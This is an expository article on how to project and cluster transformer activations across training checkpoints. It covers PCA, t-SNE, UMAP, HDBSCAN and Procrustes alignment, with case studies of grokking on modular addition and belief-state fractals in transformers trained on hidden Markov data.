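# Clustering and projecting transformer activations across training checkpoints

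## Turning activations from many checkpoints into a picture

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Training changes the network's weights slightly at each of many thousands of steps. Researchers study how the network's internals change by saving copies of it at intervals (checkpoints), running the same text through every copy, and recording the lists of numbers (activations). These lists are too long to read, so researchers reduce them to a scatterplot in two or three dimensions or sort them into groups.

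Patterns often seem to recur in these plots. A ring or a set of separate clusters appears at one training step and again at later steps, or in a second model with a different random initialization. It can be unclear whether the pattern really recurs, and whether it comes from the model or the plotting method, because the same activations can produce a stable picture or a changing one depending on choices the plot doesn't show.

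### The recorded data

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, describe it as a shared channel: each component of the network reads from the stream and adds its result back in. A layer (or block) has two such components. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. If $h$ is the residual stream at one position, the layer computes

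$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(h')),$$

where norm rescales the vector before a component reads it. (Attention also uses the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula omits.)

An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes at one token position, in one layer, for one input. Researchers can record it at several points in a layer. Ning and colleagues record six: the two normalised vectors, the raw outputs of attention and of the MLP, and the residual stream after each of the two additions. A plot of raw attention outputs and a plot of the residual stream show different vectors, even when both are labelled "layer 12".

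A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one step of training. A seed sets the random initial weights and data order that distinguish otherwise identical training runs. Recording activation vectors of $D$ numbers each at $N$ token positions, $L$ layers and $T$ checkpoints gives an array of shape $T \times L \times N \times D$.

This array is large. For the language model LLaMA-7B, Ning and colleagues used 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, which makes 131,072 positions with 4,096 numbers each. The residual stream at the end of each of the 32 layers comes to about 17 billion numbers in total, or 34 gigabytes at two bytes per number. They studied a finished model, so this covers one checkpoint, and twenty checkpoints would take twenty times as much. They compressed each LLaMA vector to 512 numbers before plotting. Most plots show only a small slice of what the researchers could have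 recorded.

The choice of tokens matters as much as the choice of layer. If a plot includes every position of every text, a large share of the points come from common words and punctuation. If it includes only the last position, each text has one point, and differences between texts dominate. Averaging over texts at each position leaves mainly the effect of position, while averaging over positions within each text leaves mainly the effect of the text. The same tokens need to appear at every checkpoint, because otherwise a change in the picture may only reflect a change in the text.

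Researchers usually also centre the vectors by subtracting a mean. With several checkpoints, they can subtract one mean taken over all the checkpoints, which keeps any drift of the whole cloud during training, or each checkpoint's own mean, which removes the drift. Some researchers then divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction remains. This helps when a few very long vectors, such as those at the first position of a text, hide the structure among the others. ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, the blog version of the same work, notes that using cosine distance in UMAP, a method described below, also avoids this problem because cosine distance ignores length. Dividing by length discards any information about the model that the lengths carry.

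### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest of the common methods and the only one below whose axes have a direct meaning. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. Take $n$ activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\mu$. Their covariance matrix is

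$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C$, the perpendicular unit vectors $v_k$ that satisfy $C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$, in order of decreasing $\lambda_k$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $v_k$, and the explained variance of component $k$ is its share of the total, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$. In the usual plot, vector $i$ has coordinates $v_1\cdot(x_i-\mu)$ and $v_2\cdot(x_i-\mu)$. Software often skips the covariance matrix and computes the singular value decomposition of the centred data, which gives the same directions.

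The explained variance should be reported with every such plot. If the first two components account for 15 percent of the variance, the plot omits the other 85 percent, so tokens that overlap in it may be far apart in the full activation space.

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, lists the assumptions behind PCA: the change of axes is linear, the new axes are perpendicular, and the directions of large variance are the important ones. He calls the last assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. His example of a failure is a person riding a ferris wheel. The angle of the wheel describes the whole motion, but PCA cannot return an angle. It returns a horizontal and a vertical axis, with equal variance if the rider's positions are evenly spaced around the wheel. The circle is easy to recognise in a two-dimensional plot, but a viewer who sees only the eigenvalues will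 count two variables instead of one.

Without centring, PCA works on $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top} = C + \mu\mu^{\top}$ instead of the covariance matrix $C$. When the mean vector $\mu$ is long compared with the spread around it, the first component points roughly along the mean, so it describes where the cloud lies relative to the origin but little about how the points differ. Ning and colleagues left out centring to keep the position of the origin in the plot. That is reasonable, but the percentages from an uncentred fit are not shares of variance and are not comparable with those from a centred fit.

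### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP give up on preserving all distances. They try to place points so that near neighbours in the original space stay near each other in the plot.

t-SNE is the older method, from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It begins by turning distances into probabilities. For each point $x_i$ it computes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

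which is high for close neighbours and practically zero for distant points. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user sets a perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbours (typical values run from 5 to 50), and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives each point that number. It then makes the probabilities symmetric, with $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, so that even an outlier has some influence on the result.

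In the plot, where point $i$ sits at $y_i$, the corresponding similarity is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

Gradient descent starts from a small random cloud of plotted points and moves them to reduce the mismatch $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. Placing two true neighbours far apart increases the mismatch much more than placing two distant points close together, so the plot shows which points are near each other more reliably than it shows larger-scale structure.

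Van der Maaten and Hinton chose a formula for $q_{ij}$ that falls off slowly with distance because a plane has too little room for points at moderate distances. In ten dimensions, for example, eleven points can all be equally far from one another, which no arrangement in a plane can reproduce. Because of this, an earlier version of the method crowded all the points towards the centre. The slow fall-off lets a moderate distance in the data become a much larger one in the plot, so the white space between groups of points in a t-SNE plot does not measure a distance in the model.

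McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but what the software computes is a weighted graph and then a layout of that graph. For each point it finds the $k$ nearest neighbours (the setting n_neighbors). If $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest one, the link from $x_i$ to neighbour $x_j$ gets the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

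with $\sigma_i$ set so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Suppose $k=4$ and the neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must add up to 2, which happens at $\sigma_i \approx 1.64$, and they come out at 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

If every distance is multiplied by ten, the nearest neighbour is at 10, $\sigma_i$ becomes about 16.4, and the four weights stay the same. This adjustment of $\sigma_i$ treats dense and sparse regions alike, and t-SNE's search for $\sigma_i$ has the same effect. But it also means that if all activation vectors spread out tenfold between two checkpoints, separate t-SNE or UMAP plots of each checkpoint won't show it.

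The link from $x_i$ to $x_j$ and the link back can have different weights, $w$ and $w'$. UMAP merges them into one link of weight $w + w' - ww'$. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) explains this by treating each weight as the probability that the link exists. The merged weight is then the probability that at least one of the two links exists. For example, two links of weight 0.5 merge into one of weight 0.75.

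For the layout, UMAP assigns every pair of plotted points the similarity $\Phi = (1 + a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b})^{-1}$. The constants $a$ and $b$ follow from the setting min-dist, which controls how tightly points may pack together. The algorithm looks for positions that minimise the cross-entropy between the merged weights, written $w_{ij}$ again here, and the similarities in the plot:

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{\Phi_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-\Phi_{ij}}\right].$$

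The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Going through all pairs would be slow, so the software samples links in proportion to their weight, pulls the two ends of each together, and pushes one end away from a few random points. It usually starts from a layout based on the eigenvectors of the graph and takes smaller and smaller steps.

McInnes and colleagues regard min-dist as essentially an aesthetic setting. The number of neighbours matters more. A small value brings out fine detail and tends to break the data into fragments, while a large value averages the detail away. There is no agreed way to choose it. Topos Institute describes trying several values and keeping the picture that looks best, and questions whether that is justified. One obvious safeguard when comparing checkpoints is to fix the settings before looking at any plots and to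 show at least one alternative value for all of them.

The axes of both plots have no meaning of their own, and a rotated or mirrored layout is equally valid. Both methods can also mislead in other ways, including by showing clusters in data that has none. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* collects common misreadings.

### Clustering

Clustering assigns each vector to a group and needs no plot. The most common algorithm, k-means, requires the user to choose the number of groups, $K$. It starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, but different starting centres can lead to different results. The method works well when groups are compact, round and of similar width. It always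 divides the vectors into $K$ groups, even when they form a single featureless cloud, so users can't tell from the assignments alone whether the clusters are real.

HDBSCAN defines a cluster as a dense region of points surrounded by sparser space. It measures how isolated each point is by the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. It then defines the separation of two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two isolation distances. Next it connects all points through the shortest available links and removes the longest links first, which splits the data into smaller and smaller groups. It ignores fragments below a minimum size and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of densities. Clusters can have any shape, the user does not set their number, and points in sparse regions stay unclustered. Density is less useful in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because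 the distances from a point to its near and far neighbours are often similar there, which makes dense regions hard to tell from sparse ones.

Clustering the full vectors and clustering their positions in a 2D plot can give different answers. For example, vectors might vary in three independent directions. The data spread smoothly along the first two, with variances of 9 and 4, and form two tight groups along the third, at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The third direction has a variance of 1.01, about 7 percent of the total, so a plot of the first two principal components shows one smooth cloud, and clustering that plot cannot recover the groups. Running k-means on the full vectors with $K=2$ also fails to recover them, because cutting the cloud in half along the first direction reduces the squared distances more than separating the groups does. HDBSCAN on the full vectors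 can find the gap if there are enough points, since the group centers are twenty standard deviations apart.

t-SNE and UMAP even out densities and stretch gaps, so density-based clusters found in their plots partly reflect the layout algorithm. A common compromise is to reduce the vectors to perhaps 50 principal components before clustering, which approximately preserves distances if the omitted components are small.

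Comparing clusters with labels that the clustering algorithm never saw is a better test than judging them by appearance. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this on finished models in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector to the internal state at one of ten token positions and asked the model which position they had altered. At each layer, they ran k-means on the activation vectors from the end of the prompt, used one set of trials to match clusters to the ten positions, and scored the matching on other trials. Guessing would give 10 percent. In all three models, the score rose sharply between two adjacent layers, and PCA plots of the residual stream changed from overlapping points to distinct clusters between the same layers. The held-out score supports the clusters seen in the plots, and the same procedure would work on a series of checkpoints.

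### One projection for all checkpoints, or one for each

With several checkpoints, one can fit a separate projection to each, fit one projection to the pooled vectors from all of them, or fit a projection to the last checkpoint only and apply it to the earlier ones. Applying a fitted projection to new vectors is easy with PCA, and Ning and colleagues reuse a fitted PCA on other sets of vectors so that the plots share a coordinate frame. Basic UMAP produces positions only for the points it was given, with no formula for new ones. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) covers extensions that can place new points, including a parametric version that trains a neural network to do the mapping.

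For example, suppose four tokens have the activation vectors (3,0), (−3,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) at checkpoint A. At checkpoint B, these vectors have rotated by 90 degrees to (0,3), (0,−3), (−1,0) and (1,0). The distance between any two tokens is the same at both checkpoints.

At A the horizontal variance is (9+9)/4 = 4.5 and the vertical variance is (1+1)/4 = 0.5, a split of 90 to 10 percent. At B the two variances are swapped. If each checkpoint is fitted separately, the first component is the horizontal direction for A and the vertical direction for B, and the two pictures are identical. Someone looking at them would conclude that nothing had happened between the checkpoints. The arrangement of the tokens is indeed the same, but the model uses different directions for it.

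In the pooled fit, the variance over all eight points is (18+2)/8 = 2.5 horizontally and 2.5 vertically, with no covariance. Every direction is then an equally good first component, so the axes the software returns are arbitrary. *Seven confluence principles*, a study of atomic charges in molecules, states the general rule that when eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is just as good. The explained variance also no longer shows the 90/10 split present at both checkpoints. The table gives the variance of each checkpoint along the first axis.

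| Fit | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Projection fixed at B | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pooled fit, if the software returns the horizontal axis | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Pooled fit, if the software returns a diagonal axis | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A rotated onto B, then a pooled fit | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The projection fixed at B needs particular caution because it can make existing structure look as if it formed during training. Along its first axis, the spread grows ninefold from A to B, even though the structure was already present at A in another direction. The full two-dimensional plot would still show this, but when activations have thousands of dimensions and only two axes are plotted, the earlier structure may lie entirely outside the plane. A simple check is to report the share of each checkpoint's variance that the fixed plane captures.

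How the vectors are prepared also affects the picture. Scaling the four vectors at A to unit length moves them to (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), which changes the 90/10 split in variance to 50/50. If the unscaled cloud at B also shifts ten units to the right, the pooled horizontal variance rises from 2.5 to 27.5. The first component then explains 92 percent of the variance, and the plot shows two well-separated clusters, one for each checkpoint. Subtracting each checkpoint's own mean removes this separation.

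The spacing of checkpoints can also change how a pooled UMAP or t-SNE plot looks. With twenty checkpoints and fifteen neighbours per point, all of a token's neighbours may be copies of the same token from other checkpoints if the checkpoints are close together in training. The plot will then tend to show one thread per token. If the checkpoints are far apart, all the neighbours may come from the same checkpoint, and the plot will tend to show one island per checkpoint.

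The last row of the table uses Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. Let the rows of $A$ and $B$ be the centred vectors of the same tokens at two checkpoints. The method minimises the summed squared distance $\|AR-B\|^2$ over all rotations $R$, normally allowing mirror images as well. The solution is $R = UV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $A^{\top}B = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. In the example, $R$ is the 90-degree turn and the remaining distance is zero. The remaining distance shows whether the arrangement is the same and $R$ shows how far it has turned, whereas a plot mixes the two together.

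A good fit is weak evidence of shared structure when there are few tokens and many dimensions. Fifty independent random 4,096-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, so some rotation will align one such set almost exactly with another, even though the two are unrelated. Fitting the rotation on some tokens and measuring the distance on others shows whether the alignment holds beyond the tokens used to fit it.

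How much alignment is necessary depends on what researchers compare. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run usually share much of their orientation, because only small updates separate their weights. A pooled fit is a reasonable starting point for them, though less so early in training, when the weights tend to change fastest. Runs from different seeds need not share any orientation. Rotating everything a transformer writes to its residual stream, and undoing the rotation wherever the network reads from it, leaves the predictions essentially unchanged, so there is little reason to expect two runs to settle on the same directions. Normalisation layers and common optimisers treat individual coordinates specially, which may weaken this argument somewhat. If a pooled plot of two seeds shows two separate clouds, the models may still have learned the same arrangement, and researchers need to align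 the clouds or compare distances between tokens to find out.

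## Modular addition and hidden Markov data: two tasks whose correct geometry is known

The most direct way to test a projection is on a task simple enough that researchers can derive the shape of the activations mathematically in advance. A network that learns modular addition should arrange the numbers in a circle, and a network that predicts symbols from a certain hidden Markov process should arrange its activations as a fractal inside a triangle. Both shapes appeared in trained transformers, but researchers needed much more analysis than a plot to find out what each shape meant.

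### The circle in modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number $p$. On a clock, $p$ is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and has to output $a+b$ modulo $p$. For $p=113$ there are 12,769 possible input pairs, which is few enough to train on some and test on all the rest.

Small networks trained on this task often reach perfect accuracy on the training questions early but keep failing on unseen ones for a long time. Then, with no change in the data, accuracy on the unseen questions rises sharply to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking.

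*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) shows PCA plots of a transformer's token embeddings at different stages of learning modular addition. Structure appeared in the plots as the network began to generalise. The plots show weights, since an embedding is the vector that the network looks up for a token. Before the first layer, the residual stream holds this same vector plus a term for the token's position.

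To explain why structure should help, Liu and colleagues studied a simpler network trained on ordinary addition. It adds the embeddings of the two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, which outputs the answer. Suppose the network has learned in training that 6 + 8 = 14. If $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, meaning the four embeddings form a parallelogram, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and gives the same answer, even if 5 + 9 never appeared in training. Liu and colleagues measured structure as the share of all possible parallelograms that the embeddings contain. Numbers evenly spaced along a line score 1, and random vectors almost always score 0. The accuracy they predicted from the embeddings alone agreed well with the accuracy they measured.

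The same reasoning gives a minimum amount of training data. Each pair of training questions with the same answer adds an equation that the embeddings should satisfy. With too few equations, the embeddings can lie off the line without penalty. For ten numbers, the calculated threshold is about 40 percent of the questions, and trained networks changed their behaviour near that point. The predicted time course matched the real one only qualitatively.

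### Fourier evidence beyond the plot

In modular addition the correct shape is a circle. In a suitable plane of the embedding space, number $a$ sits at

$$E_a \approx \bigl(\cos(w_k a),\ \sin(w_k a)\bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … runs around the circle before it returns to the start. The numbers are in order for $k=1$, as on a clock, but look scrambled for other frequencies. Without labels, the plots for all frequencies look the same. With $p=59$ and $k=17$, for example, each number sits 17/59 of a turn from the one before. Since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, the neighbours of 0 on the ring are 7 and 52.

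In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network does with these circles. They trained a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 MLP neurons on 30 percent of the pairs for $P=113$. Training ran for 40,000 passes through the data with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 passes. Without regularisation such as weight decay, grokking did not occur.

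They did not rely on PCA to find the circles. For each frequency they computed how strongly the embeddings vary with $a$ at that frequency, which amounts to the length of the vector

$$F_k = \sum_{a=0}^{P-1} E_a\, e^{-2\pi i k a/P}.$$

Rotating all the embeddings leaves this length unchanged, so researchers can compare it between checkpoints or seeds without aligning them first. An embedding matrix of random numbers would have components of about equal size at all 56 possible frequencies. The trained matrix had sizeable components at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

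Five frequencies produce five circles in ten dimensions, so a plot of the first two principal components can show at most one circle cleanly. If two circles have nearly equal variance, PCA may return axes that mix them, and the plot shows a tangled curve even though both circles are perfect.

Nanda and colleagues argue that the network combines the circles through the identity

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v,$$

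with $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, or logit, that is a sum of terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. All five cosines peak together at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Measurements at several places in the network support this account. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies $w_k$, account for nearly all of the weights that turn neuron activations into logits. Along each of those directions, one cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explains between 93 and 98 percent of the variance in the MLP activations. The five-term formula explains 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula lowered the test loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, which suggests that the part of the output the formula leaves out was noise.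 Removing the five key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the others slightly improved performance.

After identifying the mechanism, the researchers measured the loss at earlier checkpoints, once with every frequency except the key ones removed and once with only the key ones removed. Both losses changed steadily well before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, formation of the general mechanism, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps during the cleanup, when the mechanism is already in place. The PCA plots suggest a somewhat different account, in which structure and generalisation seem to arrive together, but plots at separate stages of training are probably too coarse to show which came first.

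The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also reports an explanation of grokking by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. From this explanation they predicted, and then confirmed, two further effects: ungrokking, in which a network loses its generalisation after further training on less data, and semi-grokking, in which it generalises late and only partly.

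A measure based on the five frequencies present at the end of training will miss any frequency that the network builds up early and later drops. A projection fixed at the last checkpoint has the same weakness. Plotting the strength of all 56 frequencies at every checkpoint avoids this problem.

### One circle, two algorithms?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a circle in the embeddings determines which algorithm the network uses. They trained one-layer transformers for $p=59$ in two versions, a standard one that learns where to attend and one with constant attention, which can therefore only add up what it reads from the two positions. Both versions usually produced circular embeddings in the first two principal components, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms.

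They call the method that Nanda and colleagues described the Clock. It adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, which requires multiplying the coordinates of one embedding by those of the other. Attention can do such a multiplication. Their new algorithm, the Pizza, averages the two embeddings instead:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

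This average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum. On a clock face, 3 + 5 and 9 + 11 both give 8. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies towards 4, and the midpoint of 9 and 11 lies towards 10, on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre. The network can therefore recognise the answer 8 if it ignores which side the midpoint is on. This requires an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLU neurons (neurons that replace negative values with zero). Because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, a difference of absolute values also doubles the half-angle in the formula and recovers the full sum.

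The method breaks down when two numbers sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The two algorithms therefore predict different logits:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Zhong and colleagues compared these formulas with a network with constant attention, keeping only one circle in its embeddings at a time. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct logit varies for reasons other than the distance between $a$ and $b$. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.

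Another test compared how the output responds to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings responds equally to both. The average similarity between the two responses was 99 percent with constant attention and 33 percent with standard attention. Constant attention nearly guarantees the high figure, so we can learn little from it about what training did. Zhong and colleagues got more informative results from networks that mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. They found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose. The change came at a higher share in wider networks.

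The embeddings also contained plainly visible circles that contributed little to the network's final predictions. In the constant-attention network, each of the three main circles had a companion circle, on which numbers from opposite sides of the main circle were neighbours. The companions gave only 16.7 percent accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they form early to cover the weak spot of the main circles and that weight decay later makes them mostly redundant. A series of checkpoints could test this conjecture.

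Not all networks learned circles, either. Among one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34 percent had circular embeddings. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 percent. The others showed lines, three-dimensional looping curves and other shapes. A network counted as circular only if each of its first four principal components followed a single frequency almost exactly. Some networks with good circles may have failed this test because of the weakness described above. If two perfect circles have equal variance and PCA mixes them evenly, each component scores about 0.5, far below the required average of 0.995. It seems unlikely, though, that such failures explain most of the gap.

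### The case that the two are the same

Two papers from 2025 dispute the distinction between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* re-examines a constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues published, and describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one approximate Chinese remainder algorithm. In this algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together leave one. For example, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds to some number $a$ also responds to $a\pm4$. This fits the circle, where numbers four apart are neighbours because 15 × 4 = 60 is one more than the modulus, 59.

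Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the argument with PCA. They project MLP pre-activations, the inputs to the neurons before ReLU, and group the neurons by their dominant frequency. They start from a simple model of such a neuron,

$$N(a,b)=\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{p},$$

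where the phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ vary from neuron to neuron. Expanding the cosines shows that every such neuron is a weighted sum of four functions: $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. A group of these neurons can therefore fill at most four dimensions, and the points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If both phases are equal in every neuron, only the sums $\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b$ remain. Those two numbers are the coordinates of the Pizza's added embeddings, and the points fill a disc.

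They downloaded one Pizza and one Clock network from the earlier study and ran PCA on a frequency group in each. In both, two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. A true Clock would also need only two dimensions, so the variance figure alone can't rule one out. But its points would lie on a ring, and those of the published Clock network filled a disc. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, the points formed the torus, and four components each explained about 25 percent of the variance.

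Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. In the two attention versions, these pairs clustered near $a=b$, as expected if the phases are equal. They also counted holes in the point clouds with persistent homology, which tracks the loops and cavities that remain as points are connected over growing distances. Across 100 seeds per model, both attention versions mostly gave a disc in the first layer and a disc or a circle in later ones. The method can miss a small hole, so a shape it classifies as a disc may actually be a ring.

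This is good evidence that the first-layer geometry of the two attention versions is nearly the same, but weaker evidence that their algorithms are. The statistical distance between the two versions was 0.03 for the positions of maximum activation, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 between either version and the side-by-side network. The distance between the two versions was 0.78 for the similarity of responses to $E_a$ and $E_b$, which Zhong and colleagues had used, and 0.21 for dependence on $a-b$. All of these differences were statistically significant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons under standard attention carry an extra term that depends directly on the sum, as a Clock would require. Such a term can account for less than 1 percent of the variance and still affect the output.

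Whether these networks run one algorithm or two thus depends partly on whether one compares first-layer shape or output behaviour. On either view, the circle is not a reliable guide to the rest of the network, because even on the unifying account, circular embeddings lead to a disc in some architectures and to a torus in another.

### Belief states and a predicted fractal

The second task concerns activations in the residual stream itself. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ lists the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. An observer sees only the tokens and has to guess the state. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the observer's current probabilities for the states, the correct update after token $x$ is

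$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. The vector $\eta$ is called a belief state, although nothing here requires an observer who believes anything.

For example, suppose a process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. At first, each of the three states has probability 1/3. If the first token is 1, it is either the fixed 1 (probability 2/3) or the random bit (1/3). If the second token is also 1, that second token must be the random bit, so the next token is 0.

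Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer trained on such tokens would represent the belief state in its activations. Their main example, the Mess3 process, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. In their setup, the process stays in the same state 90 percent of the time, and the token matches the resulting state 85 percent of the time. After one A, the probabilities of the three states are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. After AA they are about 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01, and after AB about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

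Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty. Each token moves every point of the triangle towards one corner, so the three possible tokens produce three shrunken copies of it. The next token produces three smaller copies inside each of these, and so on. The set of all belief states is therefore a fractal, and the theory gives the exact position in it for every string of tokens.

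Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten tokens. They recorded its final residual stream for all possible inputs. The fractal in their well-known picture does not come from PCA. They computed the correct belief state $b$ for each input and used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that make

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

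as accurate as possible, where $a$ is the activation vector. The plot shows $Wa+c$. It is the view of the 64-dimensional space that looks most like the known answer, and the points closely follow the predicted fractal.

### Controls on the regression

A regression fitted to a fractal might reproduce it even from unrelated data. To test this, Shai and colleagues randomly reassigned the same belief states among the inputs. The fit then placed all points near the centre of the triangle. This is expected, because a regression with only 64 activation values to fit 88,572 possible inputs of one to ten tokens should explain less than 0.1 percent of the variance in random pairings.

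They also fitted the regression on 20 percent of the inputs and plotted the other 80 percent. The picture was nearly the same and the error was similar. They repeated both procedures 1,000 times with new random shuffles and splits. The held-out test is somewhat easier than it sounds, because recent tokens matter most in this process and many held-out strings end in the same tokens as strings used in the fit.

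Neither control shows that training created the structure. Even an untrained transformer passes some information about recent tokens to its final layer, and a regression could use it to draw a rough triangle. Shai and colleagues found evidence against this explanation when they repeated the analysis at several points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error of the fit fell as prediction improved. Because regression cancels any rotation or rescaling of the activations, these pictures show how accurately each checkpoint represents the belief states, but not whether the model kept them in the same directions.

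It is also unclear what the fractal in Mess3 represents. The probability that the next token is A equals about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the probability of state A, so the correct next-token probabilities form a smaller copy of the same fractal. A network that predicts the next token well needs something close to that shape in its final layer, whether or not it tracks hidden states for any other purpose.

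The Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR) process separates the two explanations. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. A network that kept only the next-token prediction would merge those states. Shai and colleagues compared distances between belief states in the network with the true distances and found an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

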